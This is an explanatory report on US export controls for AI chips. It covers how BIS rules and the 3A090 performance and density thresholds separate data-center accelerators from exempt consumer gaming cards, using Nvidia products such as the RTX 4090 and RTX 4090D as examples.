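# Consumer-chip exemptions in AI hardware export controls: how rules separate data-center accelerators from gaming graphics cards

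## What export rules control and where graphics cards come in

Since October 2022, the United States has restricted exports of powerful AI chips to China and a number of other countries. The restrictions mainly target data-center accelerators, the chips that companies install in servers to train and run AI models, such as Nvidia's H100. The rules are looser for chips made for personal computers and gaming. Most of these need no permission, but exporters must notify the US government before sending the fastest ones to China and may proceed unless it objects. These looser rules are called consumer exemptions, or carve-outs.

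The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the rules. In *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), BIS gave military reasons for them. It said that AI models trained on advanced chips can improve the design and use of weapons of mass destruction, advanced conventional weapons and surveillance systems, and that China wants such models to help it overtake the armed forces of the United States and its allies. These reasons don't concern video games, but graphics cards come under the rules because they do much the same arithmetic as accelerators, sometimes with the same chip.

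### One chip design, several products

A graphics processing unit, or GPU, is a chip built to draw images. To show a three-dimensional scene made of triangles from a new angle, the chip multiplies the coordinates of every corner by a small grid of numbers (a matrix), then calculates a color for each of several million pixels. It repeats this dozens of times a second. Because the color of one pixel rarely depends on its neighbor's, a GPU has thousands of simple arithmetic units working in parallel, while an ordinary processor has a few complex ones.

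Neural networks, the programs behind today's AI models, also rely on matrix multiplication. Each layer multiplies a list of numbers by a matrix of adjustable weights and adds up the products. The elementary step, called a multiply-accumulate, multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a third. During training, a computer runs examples through the network, measures the error and works backward through the layers to calculate how to change each weight. This backward pass is mostly matrix multiplication too. Since 2018, Nvidia's gaming chips have also included tensor cores, special units for matrix multiplication that help turn low-resolution images into sharper ones. A gaming card therefore contains the same type of hardware as an AI accelerator, though usually less of it.

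Chip companies also have a commercial reason to blur the line. Designing a large chip costs a great deal, and few copies come out of the factory without a flaw. It pays to sell one design to several kinds of customer and to switch off the faulty parts. Nvidia's AD102, a die (a single piece of silicon) from 2022 with about 76 billion transistors on some 608 square millimeters, went into all of the following products:

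| Product | Sold for | Compute blocks switched on, of 144 | Memory | Cooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GeForce RTX 4090 | Gaming PCs | 128 | 24 GB | Large cooler with its own fans |
| RTX 6000 Ada Generation | Professional workstations | 142 | 48 GB | Slim cooler with one fan |
| L40S | Servers | 142 | 48 GB | No fan; the server blows air through it |

The gaming card uses the same silicon but has half the memory, somewhat fewer active blocks, and a bulky cooler that makes it awkward to pack into a server. An inspector who held a bare AD102 die could not tell which of these products it would become. Its performance would not be final either, because manufacturers often reduce a chip's performance during testing and packaging, according to CSET, a research center at Georgetown University.

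Nvidia's strongest accelerators, including the H100, use dies that never appear in gaming cards. Products one tier below still share dies with gaming cards. For example, Nvidia uses the 2025 GB202 die in both the GeForce RTX 5090 and the RTX PRO 6000, which comes in workstation and server editions.

### How a US export control works

BIS lists sensitive goods, software and technology in the Commerce Control List. Items that are subject to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) but not on the list are classified as EAR99, according to *The Commerce Control List* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations. Most EAR99 goods can be exported without a license.

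Each entry on the control list has a code. In 3A090, the entry for advanced chips, the 3 stands for electronics and the A for physical goods, as opposed to software or know-how. Paragraph .a covers the more powerful chips, .b covers a less powerful group, and .c covers high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory used in top accelerators. Total processing performance and performance density determine whether a chip falls under .a or .b. The first is roughly the chip's peak arithmetic speed, and the second is that figure divided by the area of the silicon.

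BIS reprinted the entry in a February 2025 correction to its *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). The entry's performance formula counts multiply-accumulate steps, and its list of covered chip types begins with graphics processors. A note exempts most consumer chips, namely those that are not designed or marketed for data centers and that perform below a set level. The exemption extends to products that contain the chip, so an exempt graphics chip does not make a gaming laptop a controlled computer.

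Listing an item creates a license requirement rather than a ban. Anyone who wants to ship the item to certain destinations must first get permission from BIS, which announces in advance how it will review applications. It refuses most of them under a presumption of denial, grants most under a presumption of approval, and otherwise decides case by case. BIS can change this review policy without changing the list. In January 2026, its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved Nvidia's H200, AMD's MI325X and less advanced chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review for exports from the United States to users in China or Macau. The conditions include testing by an independent American laboratory and a limit on shipments of each product to China and Macau, which may not exceed half of what its maker has shipped to customers in the United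 States. Exporting H200s to China still requires a license.

A license exception lets an exporter ship without an individual license if it meets stated conditions. Two exceptions apply to fast consumer chips. Under Notified Advanced Computing (NAC), the exporter notifies BIS and waits before shipping to China and other arms-embargoed destinations. Advanced Computing Authorized (ACA) covers certain other destinations and requires no notification. After the October 2023 rule, CSET sorted more than 100 chips into those that needed an ordinary license, those that qualified for an exception and those that were not controlled. In its examples, an exporter sending an H100 to China would need a license and probably not get it, while one sending an RTX 4090 there could use the quicker notification procedure. The H100 example is out of date because the January 2026 policy extends to chips weaker than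 the H200, such as the H100.

Whether a shipment needs a license depends on its destination. BIS's *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740* sorts countries into lettered groups. Group D lists countries of concern, with a numbered column for each concern, including D:1 for national security, D:4 for missile technology and D:5 for US arms embargoes. China, Russia, Iran and North Korea are all in D:5. Macau is not, so the chip rules always name it separately. Hong Kong counts as part of China. Groups A:5 and A:6 list friendly countries, and under the chip controls, membership in either overrides membership in D:1 or D:4. This exempts Israel from those controls.

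The destinations that require a license have changed repeatedly. In 2022 they were China and Macau. The October 2023 rule added 43 countries by CSET's count, most of them in the Middle East, Africa and Central Asia, because BIS feared that chips would reach China through them. In January 2025 BIS extended the requirement for .a chips to the whole world, then declined to enforce most of the extension. Since November 19, 2026, the requirement has again applied to country groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, plus Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). In those five countries, qualifying buyers headquartered in the United States are exempt, though the exporter must report the sale.

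### Foreign factories and foreign subsidiaries

Nvidia designs its chips in California, but the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactured the AD102, and a finished card can go from an Asian factory to an Asian shop without entering the United States. American rules still apply to it because, under the foreign direct product rule, BIS claims authority over certain goods that companies make abroad with American technology, software or equipment. The rule can also cover Chinese designs. In an example from CSET, a Chinese firm designs a controlled chip with American design software and needs a license to send the file to TSMC. If the firm sends it without one, TSMC may become party to a violation by making the chip. The version of the rule for advanced chips applies to all destinations. According to Morrison Foerster, BIS kept that worldwide scope in November 2026 while rescinding most of the January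 2025 regulation.

Controls based on destination leave a gap, since a Chinese company can buy through a subsidiary in another country. BIS's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023) announced a license requirement for sales of controlled chips to any company that has its headquarters, or whose ultimate parent has its headquarters, in China, another arms-embargoed country or Macau, wherever the buyer is located. According to CSET, this was the first BIS control based on the buyer's headquarters.

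That headquarters requirement took effect on November 17, 2023, but a drafting accident later made it unclear whether it still applied. In January 2025, BIS's AI Diffusion Rule, a plan for worldwide licensing of advanced chips, absorbed the headquarters requirement for .a chips into its own global one. In May 2025, BIS announced that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule's new requirements. After exporters asked whether the older requirement still applied, BIS confirmed that it did in *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*, issued on May 31, 2026. Because the headquarters requirement predates the Diffusion Rule, a sale of .a chips to a Chinese company's subsidiary abroad needs a license unless one of certain license exceptions is available. Those exceptions matter for the fastest gaming cards, which are also .a chips.

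The guidance lets "bona fide operators" of data centers keep using their current chips until further notice. Rosenbaum and Levitt (2026), in *BIS Publishes Guidance Regarding License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*, note that BIS did not define the phrase. They also explain that the law was unsettled by then. On May 12 the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, had found that BIS's promise not to enforce the Diffusion Rule was a rule too, and that it could not formally take effect until BIS submitted it to Congress.

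In its January 2026 policy, BIS kept the presumption of denial for Chinese companies' subsidiaries outside China, even for H200-class chips. On paper, a Chinese firm therefore had a better chance of getting such chips for a data center in China than for one in Germany.

### The rules in order

Three of the regulations below share the opening title *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, so the dates are the better guide.

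- October 2022: BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) first controlled advanced computing chips.
- October 2023: BIS rewrote entry 3A090, added countries and introduced the consumer exemption and the NAC exception.
- April 2024: BIS, in a further *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, corrected and clarified the 2023 rules.
- January 2025: BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule and, days later, a second rule with due-diligence duties for chip foundries and packaging companies.
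- May 2025: BIS announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule.
- January 2026: BIS opened case-by-case review for H200-class chips to China and Macau.
- May 2026: BIS confirmed the license requirement for companies with headquarters in China, wherever they operate.
- November 2026: BIS rescinded most of the AI Diffusion Rule, added five countries and began to control remote access to large data centers.

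Morrison Foerster's list of the main changes for November 2026 includes no changes to the 3A090 performance thresholds or the consumer-chip exemption. The October 2023 design is still the relevant one for graphics cards.

### Why arithmetic speed cannot separate them

The October 2022 rule hardly affected gaming cards because it applied to chips that combined high performance with a fast interconnect, the links through which chips exchange data while working on the same task. Gaming cards have no such links. Nvidia responded by designing accelerators for the Chinese market with interconnects slow enough to fall outside the rule. BIS concluded, according to CSET, that these chips could train AI models nearly as well as the forbidden ones, and in October 2023 it removed interconnect speed from the rule's criteria.

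Without it, the strongest gaming card of the day, the RTX 4090, exceeded the control threshold. By BIS's measure of processing performance, the card scores slightly higher than the A100, a data-center accelerator Nvidia introduced in 2020, which the first rule had kept out of China. The H100 scores about three times as high as either.

CSET thinks BIS officials likely wanted to lower the performance threshold from 4,800 to 1,600 because buyers who cannot get the best chips can partly compensate by using more of the weaker ones. A threshold of 1,600 alone would have covered a range of gaming chips and some data-center chips that were no longer in production, which the government did not want to control. BIS therefore added tests for a chip's performance density and intended use.

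Companies sell millions of gaming cards, mostly to people who play games. If BIS used only a speed limit, it could not restrict the A100 without also restricting the RTX 4090. Separating gaming cards from AI accelerators by speed gets harder with each generation of graphics chips, because gaming cards keep getting faster while accelerators from a few years ago remain useful for AI.

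## Why consumer chips are exempted at all

If a fast gaming card does the same arithmetic as an accelerator, BIS needs a reason to exempt it. The usual argument is that licensing gaming cards would improve security too little to justify burdening people who only want to play games and reducing American chipmakers' sales. On this view, the cards are poor substitutes for accelerators, so a buyer who wants to train large AI models gains little from them. They also sell by the million and are often resold, so no agency could keep track of them. BIS's own explanation was much narrower, and the fuller argument has to be pieced together from BIS, the chip industry and researchers who design international agreements on AI.

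### BIS's stated reasons

In the long preamble to the October 2023 rule, BIS answered 43 public comments and explained each change. It wrote little about consumers and did not discuss games. It said in one sentence that the exemption was meant to stop the wider thresholds from catching more and more chips not meant for data centers. Elsewhere it said that it preferred focused controls, which leave civilian trade alone where possible. It added that China's policy of merging military and civilian industry makes purely civilian sales hard to identify.

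BIS described License Exception NAC, the notification procedure for the fastest consumer chips, as an exception for "consumer-grade" chips with AI capabilities. It said that advance notice would let it and other agencies evaluate the security risk. BIS was not sure that its criteria were right, and in the same document it asked the public how to narrow the thresholds to chips that matter for training large AI systems and how to define more exactly which chips are not meant for data centers.

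BIS had good reason to worry about thresholds becoming outdated. In 1999 American rules measured computers in millions of theoretical operations per second, or MTOPS. Exporters had to notify the government before shipping anything above 2,000 MTOPS to about 50 countries, including China, Russia and India, and needed a license if an agency objected. The government had chosen that level in the mid-1990s, when no personal computer came near it. In August 1999 Apple announced the Power Mac G4, a desktop computer that started at $1,599 and exceeded the limit. Apple used the restriction in a television commercial that showed tanks surrounding the machine while a narrator said the government had classified a personal computer as a weapon.

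President Clinton announced a higher limit in July 1999, but the law gave Congress 180 days to review the change, so the old notification level stayed in force until early 2000. By early 2002 the limit for the same group of countries was 190,000 MTOPS, 95 times the level that had applied to the G4. Because the limit was a fixed number, an ordinary desktop had become a controlled item within a few years, and the government had to keep raising the limit as computers got faster.

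The consumer exemption partly solves this problem, but it covers only chips with a total processing performance below 4,800. As gaming cards get faster, more of them will reach that fixed limit, and BIS will have to raise it or handle a growing share of the gaming market through notifications.

### Can gaming cards replace accelerators?

The main argument for treating gaming cards as poor substitutes for data-center accelerators is that they have less memory and lack fast links between chips. A large AI model doesn't fit in one card's memory, so it has to be split across many chips, which exchange results at every step of training. How much these limits matter to a buyer depends on the type of work.

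Large companies act as if they would lose something by using gaming cards instead of data-center chips. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) notes that Nvidia's best gaming cards are not dramatically weaker for AI than its best data-center chips and arguably give more performance for the money, yet major companies do not build on them, for a mix of legal and practical reasons. This evidence is weaker than it looks because it comes mostly from companies that can buy data-center chips. For a company that cannot, the alternative to a gaming card is a slower domestic chip or no chip at all.

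BIS, too, saw a risk in the fastest gaming cards. When it explained the rule, it grouped them with chips that are less powerful than the best accelerators but that a well-funded buyer could still use to train large AI systems. It also feared that buyers would combine many small data-center chips to match a few forbidden ones. Buyers can do the same with gaming cards, though less conveniently.

The chip industry has used the consumer exemption to argue for looser rules on data-center chips. In January 2024, the Semiconductor Industry Association (2024), a trade group whose members account for more than 99 percent of the American chip industry's revenue, commented on the rule. Since consumer chips with a processing performance below 4,800 are exempt, it saw no logical reason why a dense data-center chip below 4,800 should not at least qualify for the notification procedure. The association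 would be right if processing performance were all that mattered. The exemption makes sense only if other differences between gaming cards and accelerators, such as memory and links between chips, limit what a buyer can do with gaming cards.

A determined buyer can build a supercomputer from consumer hardware, as the US Air Force has shown. In late 2010, its research laboratory in Rome, New York, presented the Condor Cluster, which combined 1,760 PlayStation 3 consoles and 168 graphics processors with 84 servers to coordinate them. It could perform about 500 trillion operations per second and cost around $2 million, which the laboratory put at 5 to 10 percent of the price of a comparable system built from ordinary parts. The Air Force used it to process radar and satellite images and to study pattern recognition.

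Condor's consoles were poor substitutes by the usual criteria, since each had only 256 megabytes of main memory and an ordinary network connection. These limits mattered little for images, which can be cut into pieces and processed separately. Training a large AI model is harder to divide this way, but running many copies of a smaller, finished model is much easier, since each card can answer its own requests. Condor is therefore evidence against any general claim that consumer hardware is useless for military work, though it does not show that gaming cards can train the largest models. It also shows a gap in any threshold that applies to one chip at a time, because a limit on the speed of a single console would have missed a machine built from 1,760 of them.

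Condor also depended on Sony continuing to let users install other operating systems on the consoles. The Air Force ran Linux on them, and in April 2010 a Sony software update removed that option. The laboratory could leave its existing consoles without the update, but it could not use updated ones as replacements.

### Can anyone police a product sold in shops?

The Semiconductor Industry Association made the strongest version of this claim when it asked BIS for a mass-market exclusion covering chips that are "not susceptible of effective control because of the way they are sold." It modeled the request on an existing exclusion for software. A chip would be exempt if shops sold it from stock to anyone, over the counter, by mail, by telephone or online, and if buyers could install it without much help from the supplier.

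The proposal would have been far broader than the exemption BIS wrote, because it set no ceiling on performance. Almost any card in a computer shop would have qualified, including the RTX 4090. A manufacturer could also have avoided controls on a fast chip by choosing how to sell it. BIS has kept its own version, under which a fast chip stays on the control list even if it is widely sold in shops.

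Japan took the opposite approach in April 2000, when its trade ministry placed the PlayStation 2 under export control. Sony had launched the console in Japan a few weeks earlier and sold close to a million in the first days. Officials thought its graphics processing might help guide missiles. Anyone taking more than 50,000 yen's worth of the equipment out of the country needed permission. A console cost 39,800 yen, so a traveler could take one abroad freely but needed permission for two.

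Despite the restriction, Sony obtained the approvals it needed, launched the PlayStation 2 in North America that October and in Europe in November, and eventually sold more than 150 million worldwide. The ministry could deal with Sony as a single company, but it had no comparable control over a console after a shop in another country had sold it.

An agency can control consumer graphics cards at the top of the supply chain, where a few companies ship in bulk, even though it has no hope of tracking millions of owners. Jon Peddie Research, a market research firm, counted about 11.6 million desktop graphics cards shipped worldwide in the second quarter of 2025 and put Nvidia's share at 94 percent. A government that wants to know where new cards go can start with Nvidia and the companies that build cards around its chips.

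The notification procedure can cover bulk exports of a mass-market product. An exporter has to notify BIS only once per purchase order, even if the order ships in several batches. BIS expected about 3,000 notifications a year for all eligible chips, including weaker data-center chips, and estimated that the paperwork would take 950 hours in total, or about 19 minutes per notification.

Transfers inside China require no notification, so a distributor who has lawfully imported a shipment can resell the cards without telling BIS. The exception still forbids sales to military users, but a seller in a chain of small resellers may not know who the final user is. The difficulty of policing is therefore a good argument against controls on individual owners but a weak one against controls on large shipments.

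### What control would cost

Until early 2026, Nvidia reported its gaming revenue separately. In the fiscal year that ended in January 2026, gaming brought in $16.0 billion and data centers $193.7 billion, according to The Energy Mag's *Nvidia Revenue Tops $216B as Blackwell Ramp Lifts Data Center Sales* (2026). Gaming revenue grew 41 percent that year but made up only about 7 percent of the company's total.

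Nvidia (2026) then changed how it reports revenue. It now uses two lines, Data Center and Edge Computing, and the second combines PCs and game consoles with workstations, robots, cars and equipment for mobile networks. In the quarter that ended on October 25, 2026, Data Center revenue was $107.6 billion and Edge Computing revenue was about $8.2 billion (Blackwood, 2026). If gaming kept the share of Edge Computing that it had in the previous fiscal year, its revenue would be roughly $6 billion.

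| Nvidia's revenue, in billions of dollars | Total | Edge Computing (includes gaming) | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarter ended April 2024 | 26.0 | 3.5 | 13% |
| Quarter ended April 2025 | 44.1 | 5.0 | 11% |
| Quarter ended April 2026 | 81.6 | 6.4 | 8% |
| Quarter ended October 2026 | 115.8 | 8.2 | 7% |

The first three rows come from Nvidia's restated quarterly figures. The consumer business more than doubled in two and a half years while its share of revenue fell by almost half.

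Stricter rules would put only a fraction of this money at risk, because they would affect sales to China and the other listed destinations but not sales in countries such as the United States or Germany. The Semiconductor Industry Association put China's share of American chip sales at 35 percent in 2022. That figure covers chips of every kind, so it is only a rough guide to graphics cards. If the share were the same for graphics cards, Nvidia's gaming sales to China would have been worth about $5.6 billion in the last full fiscal year, or less than 3 percent of the company's revenue. A rule limited to the fastest cards would affect less than that.

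The association also argued that broader controls help foreign competitors catch up. American chip companies make more than 80 percent of their sales abroad and use the proceeds to pay for research. When a government controls only the most advanced products, foreign competitors have a small market to aim at and a strong incentive to settle for cheaper goods. Controlling less powerful products as well opens a large market to those competitors, and the revenue can fund their own research. By this reasoning, a ban on graphics cards could give Chinese chip designers millions of customers they could not otherwise win.

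The association represents the sellers, and it offered this as a general account of the industry without testing it on gaming chips. The mechanism is plausible, but it applies at least as well to accelerators, which BIS controls even though they earn Nvidia many times more than gaming does. When commenters warned about lost trade, BIS replied that it had considered such concerns but that they could not deter it from protecting national security. Lost revenue alone therefore cannot explain why BIS treats gaming cards more gently. BIS must also believe that a gaming card sold to China does less harm than an accelerator.

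The burden on ordinary buyers depends on the form of the control. A license requirement with a presumption of denial would in effect take a card off the Chinese market, and most of the people who lost access to it would be those who wanted it for games. Notification is lighter on paper, but the association called it "effectively a new license requirement" because the exporter still has to wait for the government's answer. It asked BIS to review each product and customer once and then accept annual reports, or to let companies report after shipping. Either change would reduce delays, but reporting after shipping would also remove the chance to stop a suspicious order.

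### From an AI treaty to an export control

Aarne and Petrie judge that the drawbacks of restricting consumer chips would outweigh the benefits. They consider a future international agreement under which AI chips would carry a tamper-resistant security processor that could prove to other countries what the chip had been doing, or block forbidden uses. The parties would have to decide which chips need this processor. Aarne and Petrie think the parties could probably leave out consumer graphics cards, provided that they make reasonable efforts to limit the cards' usefulness in large clusters and to stop any one buyer from stockpiling them.

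They expect states and large companies to keep to such an agreement because cheating would be detected. Inspectors would visit data centers, intelligence agencies would look for hidden ones, and a buyer who acquired a large share of the world's gaming cards would attract attention. Distributors could also be asked to prove that a random sample of their cards had gone to ordinary customers. Criminals and terrorists might still gather small numbers of cards, enough to adapt or run an existing model. Limits on new sales would do little to stop them, because governments could not practically recall the cards that people already own. The proposal would leave such groups to the police and intelligence services.

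Much of this reasoning fails when one country imposes the control on another. China has not agreed to the American rules and does not admit American inspectors to its data centers. A Chinese company that fills a data center with gaming cards breaks no agreement. American intelligence might discover the data center, and BIS could then restrict further sales to the company, but the company would keep the cards it already had.

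An export control also creates different incentives from the treaty. Under the treaty, a large company could buy as many accelerators as it liked if it accepted the security device, so it would have little reason to buy gaming cards. An export control takes the accelerators away, which creates demand for substitutes. Companies' behavior under the treaty would therefore be weak evidence of how they would behave under an export control.

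Aarne and Petrie also doubt that enough consumer cards exist for a stockpile to matter. This may be true for the largest training projects, but smaller ones need fewer cards. By BIS's measure of processing performance, about three RTX 4090s equal one H100, so 30,000 of them would match 10,000 H100s. That is about 0.25% of the desktop cards that manufacturers shipped in one quarter of 2025. Most cards are much weaker than a 4090, and the comparison ignores the gaming cards' smaller memory and slower links. Even so, a buyer could collect a useful number without taking a noticeable share of the whole market.

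The argument about existing cards partly applies to export controls. The United States cannot recall gaming cards from China, just as a treaty body could not recall them from private homes. A ban on new sales would come too late to stop a small group that needs a few dozen cards, because it could use those already in circulation. But limits on new sales would slow a company that needs tens of thousands of matching cards. It would have to buy used ones from many owners, and those cards would fall further behind each new generation of chips.

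The case for an exemption is strongest for ordinary cards, because they make up most of the market and each is of little use for large AI projects. It is weakest for the few fastest models, because they are worth the most to buyers who cannot get accelerators and a small number of companies ship them in bulk.

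## Drawing the line by computing performance

Anyone can calculate the two figures that place a chip in 3A090, total processing performance (TPP) and performance density, from the manufacturer's published speeds and the size of the die.

### Total processing performance

The technical notes to 3A090 contain this formula:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate steps, in trillions per second. The formula doubles it because each step consists of a multiplication and an addition, which chipmakers count as two operations. Data sheets give speeds in TOPS (trillions of operations per second) or teraflops (the same for floating-point numbers). These already include the doubling, so a reader only has to multiply them by the bit length.

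The bit length is the number of binary digits in the numbers that the chip multiplies. Chips work faster with shorter numbers, and a typical tensor core performs twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones. Multiplying by the bit length offsets this difference, so 600 trillion operations per second at 8 bits and 300 trillion at 16 bits both give a TPP of 4,800. If a chip's TPP varies with bit length, the highest value counts.

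The RTX 4090, for example, has 512 tensor cores. Each performs 256 8-bit multiply-accumulate steps per clock cycle, and the chip runs at up to 2.52 billion cycles per second. That makes about 330 trillion steps, or 660.6 trillion operations, per second. Multiplying the trillions of operations by 8 gives a TPP of 5,285.

Advertised speeds are often twice as high as the speeds BIS counts. Since 2020, Nvidia's tensor cores have been able to skip half of the multiplications when two out of every four neighboring weights in a model are zero. Nvidia calls this sparsity and often advertises the doubled speed, but it applies only to models that developers have pruned to fit the pattern. CSET notes that BIS counts the speed for dense matrices, which is measured without skipping zeros. Nvidia advertises the RTX 5090 at 3,352 TOPS, a sparse 4-bit speed. The dense speed is 1,676 TOPS, and multiplying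 it by the bit length of 4 gives a TPP of 6,704. A reader who mistook the advertised figure for a dense 8-bit speed would calculate a TPP of 26,816, well above the H100's.

The Bureau of Industry and Security told commenters in October 2023 that it had rewritten 3A090 partly to simplify the calculations. Journalists still made factor-of-two errors in both directions. Tom's Hardware's *No, Nvidia Isn't Breaking GPU Sanctions Against China, Says Analyst* gave the H100 a TPP of 7,912. It treated the chip's 989 teraflops at 16 bits as a sparse speed and halved it. Nvidia's data sheet lists 1,979 teraflops with sparsity, so 989 is the dense speed and the correct TPP is about 15,830. PC Gamer's *US Gov sanctions won't impact Nvidia's RTX 4090D shipping to China* (2024) told readers to double a card's highest speed before multiplying by the bit length, which would put the RTX 4090 above 10,000.

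TPP depends on the bit length of the numbers a chip multiplies but ignores the precision at which it adds up the products, which matters for training. Developers usually train models by multiplying 16-bit numbers and adding the products at 32 bits to keep rounding errors small. Nvidia's gaming cards run at half speed when they add at 32 bits instead of 16. The RTX 4090 drops from 330 to 165 teraflops, while the H100 stays at 989. An H100 therefore has three times the TPP of an RTX 4090 but six times its peak speed in this common form of training.

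### Which silicon counts as area

Performance density is TPP divided by "applicable die area" in square millimeters. BIS counts only the area of logic dies (the pieces of silicon that calculate) that have non-planar transistors. These transistors stand up from the surface of the silicon instead of lying flat in it, and chipmakers have generally used them since the 16-nanometer generation.

Exporters wanted to know what to do with memory, since a modern processor contains a lot of it. In BIS's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs) for "Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items"* (2023), dated December 29, the agency settled the main cases:

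- The whole logic die counts, including its SRAM, the fast memory that serves as a cache.
- Stacks of high-bandwidth memory do not count.
- If a package combines several small dies, or chiplets, only the logic chiplets with non-planar transistors count.
- If a manufacturer stacks logic on top of logic, the area of every layer counts.

A company can lower a chip's performance density by making the chip bigger. If older planar chiplets counted toward the area, a designer could do this cheaply by adding idle silicon. Under BIS's answers, the extra area has to be advanced logic silicon, which is expensive. A large cache still lowers the density because it adds area without adding computing performance.

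### The thresholds

A chip belongs to paragraph .a or .b of 3A090 if it meets the conditions in any one row:

| Paragraph | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| .a | 4,800 or more | Any |
| .a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| .b | 2,400 or more, but below 4,800 | 1.6 or more, but below 5.92 |
| .b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 or more, but below 5.92 |

For chips not meant for data centers, the consumer exemption overrides every row below a TPP of 4,800.

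These numbers date from October 2023 and appear unchanged. PolicyRisk's *Chip Export Rules Get Nerdy Licensing Tweak*, which summarizes the 2025 text, lists the same TPP levels, and BIS mentions no new ones in its summary of the November rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026).

The density limit of 5.92 is roughly the density of a full-size chip that just reaches the main threshold, a TPP of 4,800. A chip with exactly that TPP and density would measure 811 square millimeters, almost the same as the H100's 814, which is close to the largest die that a factory can print in one piece.

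Here are the results for nine Nvidia products, calculated from the company's published speeds:

| Product | Sold for | Dense speed (TOPS) × bits | TPP | Area (mm²) | Density | Place in 3A090 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 (SXM version) | Servers | 1,979 × 8 | 15,832 | 814 | 19.4 | .a |
| RTX 5090 | Gaming | 838 × 8 | 6,704 | 750 | 8.9 | .a |
| RTX 4090 | Gaming | 660.6 × 8 | 5,285 | 608 | 8.7 | .a |
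| A100 | Servers | 624 × 8 | 4,992 | 826 | 6.0 | .a |
| RTX 4090D | Gaming | 588.4 × 8 | 4,707 | 608 | 7.7 | Exempt; otherwise .a |
| RTX 4070 Ti | Gaming | 320.7 × 8 | 2,566 | 294 | 8.7 | Exempt; otherwise .a |
| V100 | Servers | 125 × 16 | 2,000 | 815 | 2.5 | Not covered |
| L4 | Servers | 242.5 × 8 | 1,940 | 294 | 6.6 | .a |
| L20 | Servers | 239 × 8 | 1,912 | 608 | 3.1 | Not covered |

### Why BIS added density

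If the rule limited only TPP, a company could get around it by making smaller chips. An H100 cut into four equal pieces would give four chips with a TPP of about 3,960 each, below the 4,800 limit, and a buyer could wire them together to recover most of the original performance. But each piece would have the same performance density as the whole chip, 19.4, which is far above the 5.92 threshold, so paragraph .a would still cover it.

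Density also separates new chips from old ones. The V100 accelerator from 2017 and the L4 from 2023 have almost the same TPP, but the V100 uses 815 square millimeters of silicon and up to 300 watts, while the L4 uses 294 square millimeters and 72 watts. A data center with a fixed supply of electricity could run about four L4s in place of each V100. A TPP limit low enough to cover the L4 would also have covered the V100, but the density conditions cover only the L4. CSET describes density as a proxy for how advanced a chip is, and it works well in this comparison.

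The 1,600 floor leaves a small gap. A chip made of H100-quality silicon and smaller than about 82 square millimeters would score below 1,600, so neither paragraph would cover it, and ten such chips would roughly match an H100. BIS limits this by applying the thresholds at the highest level of integration, up to and including a circuit board, so a manufacturer cannot put the ten chips on one board and count them separately. The buyer would have to link separate boards, which is slower and more expensive.

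3A090 does not add up the performance of cards installed together, but the November 2026 rule considers total performance in one case. According to Morrison Foerster, it requires a license for advanced chips going to a data center, anywhere in the world, that provides more than 12 million TPP in total to companies headquartered in China, another arms-embargoed country or Macau. That equals about 760 H100s or 1,790 RTX 5090s. The requirement covers chips that fall under 3A090 and related entries. The RTX 4090D does not, so exporters can supply such a data center with any number of them without a license under this rule.

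### Why gaming cards score high on density

Gaming cards also contain advanced silicon, so they score high on performance density, a measure meant to single it out. Nvidia builds them on recent manufacturing processes, runs them at high clock speeds and uses little of their area for features that only scientists or data centers need. Every gaming card in the table has a higher performance density than the A100.

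The L4 accelerator and the RTX 4070 Ti gaming card, which use the same AD104 die, show the effect. The gaming card has all 60 of the die's compute blocks active and runs at up to 2.61 gigahertz. The L4 has 58 active blocks and runs at up to 2.04 gigahertz, partly because it has to stay within 72 watts. The gaming card therefore has a higher TPP (2,566 against 1,940) and a higher density (8.7 against 6.6). Yet the L4 falls under paragraph .a, while the RTX 4070 Ti is exempt and exporters can ship it to China without notifying anyone.

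Tom's Hardware gave both the L4 and the RTX 4070 Ti a TPP of 1,936, but that figure is correct only for the L4. The RTX 4070 Ti's TPP is higher, so the faster product is the unrestricted one. The L4 has twice the memory, 24 gigabytes against 12, and draws about a quarter of the power, which would matter a good deal in a data center. Neither TPP nor performance density directly reflects memory or power.

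Without the exemption, the second row of the threshold table would cover mainstream gaming cards. The RTX 5070, which went on sale in 2025 for $549, has a TPP of about 1,975 and a die of 263 square millimeters. Its performance density of 7.5 would place it in paragraph .a with the H100. The next card down, the RTX 5060 Ti, would remain uncontrolled only because its TPP of about 1,520 is below 1,600.

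BIS could set a strict density limit for small, efficient accelerators only because it had a separate exemption for gaming cards.

### How Nvidia cut the RTX 4090D to fit

The RTX 4090 exceeded the TPP limit of 4,800 by about 10 percent. At the end of 2023, Nvidia introduced a version for China, the RTX 4090D. According to the specifications in Tom's Hardware's *'Clarified' US sanctions do not impact Nvidia RTX 4090D 'Dragon' or H20* (2024), Nvidia reduced the active compute blocks from 128 to 114 and left the top clock speed at 2.52 gigahertz. This cut the tensor cores from 512 to 456 and the TPP from 5,285 to 4,707. At the same clock speed, a chip with 116 blocks would also have stayed under the limit, with a TPP of 4,789.

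Little else changed. The card kept its 24 gigabytes of memory and its memory bandwidth, and its power limit fell from 450 to 425 watts. Testers found it roughly 10 percent slower than the original in AI work and 5 percent slower in games.

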